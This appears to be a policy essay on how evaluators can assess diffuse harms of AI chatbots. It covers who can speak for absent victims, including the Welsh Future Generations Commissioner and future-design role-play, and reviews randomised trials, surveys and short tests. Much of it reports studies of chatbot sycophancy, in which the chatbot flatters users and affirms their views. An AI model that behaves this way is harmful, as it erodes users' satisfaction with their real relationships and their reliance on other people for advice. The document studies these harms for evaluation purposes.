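When evaluators can't invite the likely victims, they can ask a stand-in to speak for them. This could be a random sample of the public, an advocacy organisation, survivors of a similar harm, an official guardian, or people who play the part of future generations. Language models are a poor alternative, since they tend to reproduce what outsiders already imagine. A good stand-in shares the absent victims' interests and knows enough to speak about them. Stand-ins are also open to capture, where they come to serve the organisation they are supposed to challenge. People who don't know they are at risk, or don't exist yet, can't protest when someone misrepresents them, as victims normally can.

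### The public, advocates and survivors

A random sample represents victims well when everyone faces about the same risk, as users of a shopping assistant do. Some chatbot harms may be like this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever its user thinks. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. A random sample of users would therefore represent most of the people affected, though it would probably miss the rare users whose delusions a chatbot has reinforced.

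But people don't always object to what harms them. In one of the team's experiments, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. A preference survey would therefore have favoured the behaviour suspected of causing harm. People in a sample need to see evidence of the harm before judging how much it matters. Whoever selects that evidence can influence their answer, so the developer's critics should choose some of it.

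Advocacy organisations can employ people to follow a harm for years, which partly solves the problem that no single victim loses enough to campaign. Such an organisation has a good claim to speak for people who can join it and vote out its leaders, but a weaker claim to speak for everyone else. Its funding may also compromise it. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy and colleagues, 2017) examined 104 large US patient groups and found that at least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. This doesn't show that the money changed what the groups said, but it raises doubts about their independence, as a grant from an AI developer would for a digital-rights group. Even an independent group may exaggerate a danger because it raises money by warning about it.

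Survivors of a similar harm can help when the two harms are alike in the way that matters to the question. People who lost access to their savings when a bank failed could describe what an attack on a payment network would do to its customers, but not how likely an attack is. The arthritis patients who persuaded researchers to measure fatigue are close to ideal, because they were in effect speaking for later patients with the same disease. A harm from a new AI capability may be much less like its nearest precedent. The people who suffered most may also be dead or too ill to take part. A developer could choose forgiving survivors, so a clinic or a survivors' group should choose who takes part.

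### An official guardian in Wales

Wales created a guardian for future people, the Future Generations Commissioner, under its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The Act requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, and the Commissioner advises these bodies and reviews their work. A guardian of this kind needs no members and can take up a harm before it has any victims. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), the second Commissioner, Derek Walker, serves from 2023 to 2030, and his strategy includes AI.

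The results so far are mixed. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by members of the Welsh parliament, concluded that progress had been too slow. It quotes a 2025 report in which Wales's Auditor General found that the Act was influencing long-term planning and daily decisions, but that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. Several witnesses pointed out that it is hard to prove the Act caused any decision. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which an organisation adopts the Act's vocabulary without changing what it does. The Commissioner's survey of stakeholders found that 86% of respondents had a positive impression of his office, but when the committee consulted nearly 350 citizens, few knew much about the Act.

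The Commissioner's strongest power is to review a public body, which must give evidence and respond to his recommendations but needn't carry them out. Only Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe, has used this power, and only twice. She told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action.

The easiest way to capture a commissioner is through funding. The Welsh Government funds the Commissioner, who is supposed to scrutinise it. He told the committee that new accounting rules prevent him from building up the reserves that used to pay for reviews. The committee wants the government to consider having parliament appoint and fund him, and letting him take public bodies to court. Giving a commissioner too much power may also be risky. Two academics cited Israel's commissioner for future generations, who could delay legislation and whose post was abolished after one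 term.

A guardian for AI safety could demand to know why a developer had not tested for a harm, and publish the reply. Even that modest power would need an independent budget and access to the developer's test plans. The Welsh experience is useful evidence of how much influence a guardian can have, but it tells us little about whether one would notice dangers that specialists miss.

### Playing the part of future people

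The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has developed a method called future design, in which living people argue on behalf of future ones. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2019) reviews its laboratory and field experiments. In the basic experiment, groups of three choose between option A, which pays them more, and option B, which leaves more for the next group. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo et al., 2017) found that 28% of ordinary groups chose B, compared with 60% of groups in which one member played an imaginary future person.

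The RSA's *Can people be encouraged to take the needs of their distant descendants* (2021) reports that the researchers later got better results in two ways. When all three group members played future people and decided over several rounds, 85% of choices were for B. The figure was the same when nobody played a future person but the group had to explain its decision to the next generation. If the second result holds elsewhere, evaluators may not need role-play. They could instead write an explanation of each omitted test for people who will read it in 2060.

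Yahaba, a town of about 28,000 people, used the method in 2015 to plan for 2060. It formed two groups of residents, one of which took the position of people living in 2060. In interviews six months later, quoted in the Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design*, that group said it had been able to reconcile present and future interests. The town evidently found the approach useful, since it set up a Future Strategy Section in 2023, according to a project record in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants. But participants' satisfaction does not show that the plan will serve the residents of 2060 better.

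In the laboratory, everyone knew that the next group wanted more money. We know much less about what people will want from AI in 2060, and someone who plays one of them has only today's knowledge. The method can make a team care more about future people, but the team can't use it to learn which harms those people will face. It is also easy to bias, because a developer that describes a 2060 of cured diseases will hear different worries from one that describes a 2060 in which few doctors can work without AI. The players should consider both.

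### Why one conversation is not enough

Stand-ins can argue that a diffuse harm such as skill loss deserves a test, but someone still has to design one. Skill loss is hard to detect by prompting a model, because it is a change in the user, and every answer that contributes to it may be correct. For example, a student who receives a sensible essay plan each day for a year may end up unable to plan an essay alone.

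People affected by AI may not notice that it is harming them. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes harms that are "asymptomatic" at first and later become a chronic loss of skill. During the study, professionals recalled near-misses that they had never connected with losing their skills. One physicist admitted that they sometimes doubted their own judgement even when they disagreed with the AI.

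Other harms are too small to see in one person. Suppose a chatbot lowers its users' wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people normally differ). Many users would still be better off than the average non-user, and a trial would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yet if wellbeing follows a bell curve, the share of users with wellbeing as low as today's bottom 5% would rise from 5% to about 7.4%. Among 100 million users, that is about 2.4 million more people.

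Damage to something shared is even harder to test for. A trial compares people who use a system with people who don't, but both groups live in the same society. If fake videos make courts and voters distrust real recordings, the people in the comparison group suffer too, and the trial may show no difference. Researchers would have to compare whole communities or follow a society over time.

### Randomised trials over weeks

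In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to systems by chance, so later differences between the groups probably come from the systems. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

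In the current version of their paper, the researchers report no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Heavier users in the trial tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also could not show whether they would have been better off without it.

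*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group without a chatbot and found no significant overall effect on social health after three weeks, but it had only 183 participants. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily miss an effect half that size.

In a larger trial between January and April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with chatbots had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal problems, such as whether to end a friendship. The table shows the differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups in standard deviations.

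| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Size of effect | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot for advice | Weaker by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | About the same | 0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | Slightly lower | 0.08 | No |
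| Intellectual humility | About the same | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Slightly higher | 0.06 | No |

This is the strongest study of a diffuse harm among those described here, because it is large and randomised and isolates one behaviour of the chatbot. Its results are still modest, since the researchers named four main outcomes in advance and only the preference for advice clearly differed. They registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so another team should replicate that finding before anyone relies on it. They also chose topics on which uncritical support could do damage, which probably made the effects larger than in everyday use.

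But unlike many commercial chatbots, theirs forgot each conversation when it ended. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) raises the broader question of how well a chatbot supplied by researchers can stand in for a companion someone has chosen. A trial could overstate the harm for some users and understate it for others.

### Surveys, usage data and short tests

Repeated surveys can cover much longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with personalities, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, partly because people had less contact with other humans. But only 439 people (37.1%) answered the second survey. The results could understate the harm if those who had become most unhappy were the least likely to reply, or overstate it if they were the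 most likely. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out. Users also weren't randomly assigned to keep a companion, so some other change in their lives may explain part of the link.

Usage data show what people do outside studies. Phang and colleagues' *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which the MIT Media Lab lists as a companion to Fang and colleagues' trial, used automated tools to look for emotional content in millions of conversations and found that a small share of users accounted for much of it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar analysis of conversations with Claude, in which sycophancy was most common when people asked for relationship advice. Evaluators can learn from such data which behaviour to test and how often it occurs, but not how it affects users outside the conversation,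 such as whether a user has stopped calling her sister. Usually only the developer has the data, so outsiders can't study them without its permission.

The design that needs the fewest resources is a short test of a behaviour that may cause the harm. An evaluator can send a model a few hundred personal dilemmas and count how often it endorses a bad plan. An experiment with human participants can also measure the first signs of harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people who worked on mathematics or reading problems. After only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, people gave up more readily and did worse on their own.

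*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a weaker pattern with logic puzzles. People without AI improved their scores by 1.95 points, compared with 1.66 when AI help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. The difference between no AI and cheap AI passed only a lenient statistical test, so it could well be due to chance.

### Can a short test predict the long-term harm?

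Evaluators shouldn't assume that a short-term measure can stand in for later harm. In medicine, drugs have improved such a measure while increasing deaths. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a known sign of danger. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its main results in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

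Early signs have also misled researchers studying AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial of chatbots that tried to build a relationship with the user. These chatbots made people feel about 2.5 percentage points better in the moment than chatbots that avoided a relationship. A one-day test would have found only this benefit, but it shrank with repeated use, and after a month there was no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

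The evidence on sycophancy is a little more encouraging. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people in another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about their problem enough (0.26). In the three-week trial, participants were less satisfied with other people, which fits the first result. They didn't spend less time with others, though the second result might have suggested they would. The two experiments also involved different people, so they can't show whether those who reacted most strongly to one conversation changed most over three weeks.

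The team had checked each chatbot's sycophancy before the experiments, partly with automated tests, so a short test did distinguish two chatbots whose users later gave different answers. That gives some support for using short tests, but the researchers had built the two chatbots to behave very differently, and results over three weeks may not hold over a year. There is less evidence on skill loss. The 10-to-15-minute experiments don't show whether the effect accumulates with daily use, wears off overnight or disappears as people learn when to work alone. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a four-month study in which people who used AI assistants consistently underperformed, but the sample was small.

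Researchers could check directly whether a short set of test prompts predicts harm to users. They might take six versions of a model that differ in how much they flatter, score each one with the prompts, and give each to 400 randomly chosen people for six months. If the versions that scored worst also had the worst effects, evaluators could screen later models with the prompts alone. Researchers would need to repeat the trial occasionally, since a new model might cause the same harm through a different behaviour.

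### When is a long study worth its cost?

The organisers of the 2023 public vote on AI risks wanted longer studies of overreliance, but no developer can afford one for every diffuse harm. A team could decide as follows:

1. **Name the decision.** Write down which release or safeguard the study could affect, and what result would change it. If no result would change anything, the study may still be good science, but it shouldn't use up the time for safety testing.
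2. **Look for a cheaper answer.** If usage data or a short test could settle the matter, use that. If the safeguard itself costs very little, adopt it without a study.
3. **Ask what happens if the harm comes to light late.** Check separately whether the developer could still change the product and whether the people harmed could recover.
4. **Work out the size.** Decide what the smallest effect worth acting on is, then calculate how many people it takes to detect it. A study that is too small may produce false reassurance.
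5. **Set dates.** Publish when the study will start and report, and what the developer will do in the meantime.

Whether a study is worth its cost depends partly on how likely the developer is to act on the result, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a harm would cost each of 100 million users $10 a year, or $1 billion in total, and there is a 5% chance that it is real. A study has an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it is real, the developer has a 50% chance of acting on the result, and the safeguard would prevent half the loss. The study is then worth $1 billion × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $10 million for each year of harm it could prevent. If the study costs $2 million, one year's benefit is five times the cost, but if the chance that the developer acts is below 10%, one year's benefit no longer covers it. The calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms. It also adds up small losses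 across many people, which some rules for weighing harms don't allow.

How many years of harm an early study could prevent depends on whether the harm is reversible. If complaints would reveal the harm after three years anyway, an early study prevents at most three years of losses for people who recover as soon as the product changes, but it could prevent lifelong losses for people who would never recover. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that the cognitive effects of heavy chatbot use are hard to reverse. That is plausible for someone who never learned a skill, but a trial would have to test people again after some months without AI to find out how well others recover.

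| Case | Could a result change a decision? | Could people undo the harm later? | Sensible course |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's chatbot flatters its users | Yes, the company can retrain it | Probably in part | Reduce the flattery now, and run a trial if doing so has a serious cost |
| Trainee doctors read scans with AI | Yes, hospitals could require practice without it | Doubtful for doctors who never learn | Start a trial before most hospitals adopt the system |
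| A developer plans to let anyone download a model | Yes, but only before release | No, copies would remain in use | Finish the study first, or delay the download |
| Fake videos weaken trust in evidence | Rarely for one developer, since other tools exist | Slowly, if at all | Have a public body fund repeated surveys |

Waiting a year for a result would deprive people of whatever good the product does. If the developer can still change the product, a staged release is often better. The developer first offers a feature to a randomly chosen group of users who have volunteered, and compares them with volunteers who are still waiting. This limits the number of people exposed.

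The developer pays for the safeguard, so it shouldn't decide alone how large an effect has to be before it acts. A random sample of the public could set that threshold for flattery after seeing the trial results. For a downloadable model, an independent guardian would be a better choice, since many of the people at risk are too young to answer a survey or not yet born.
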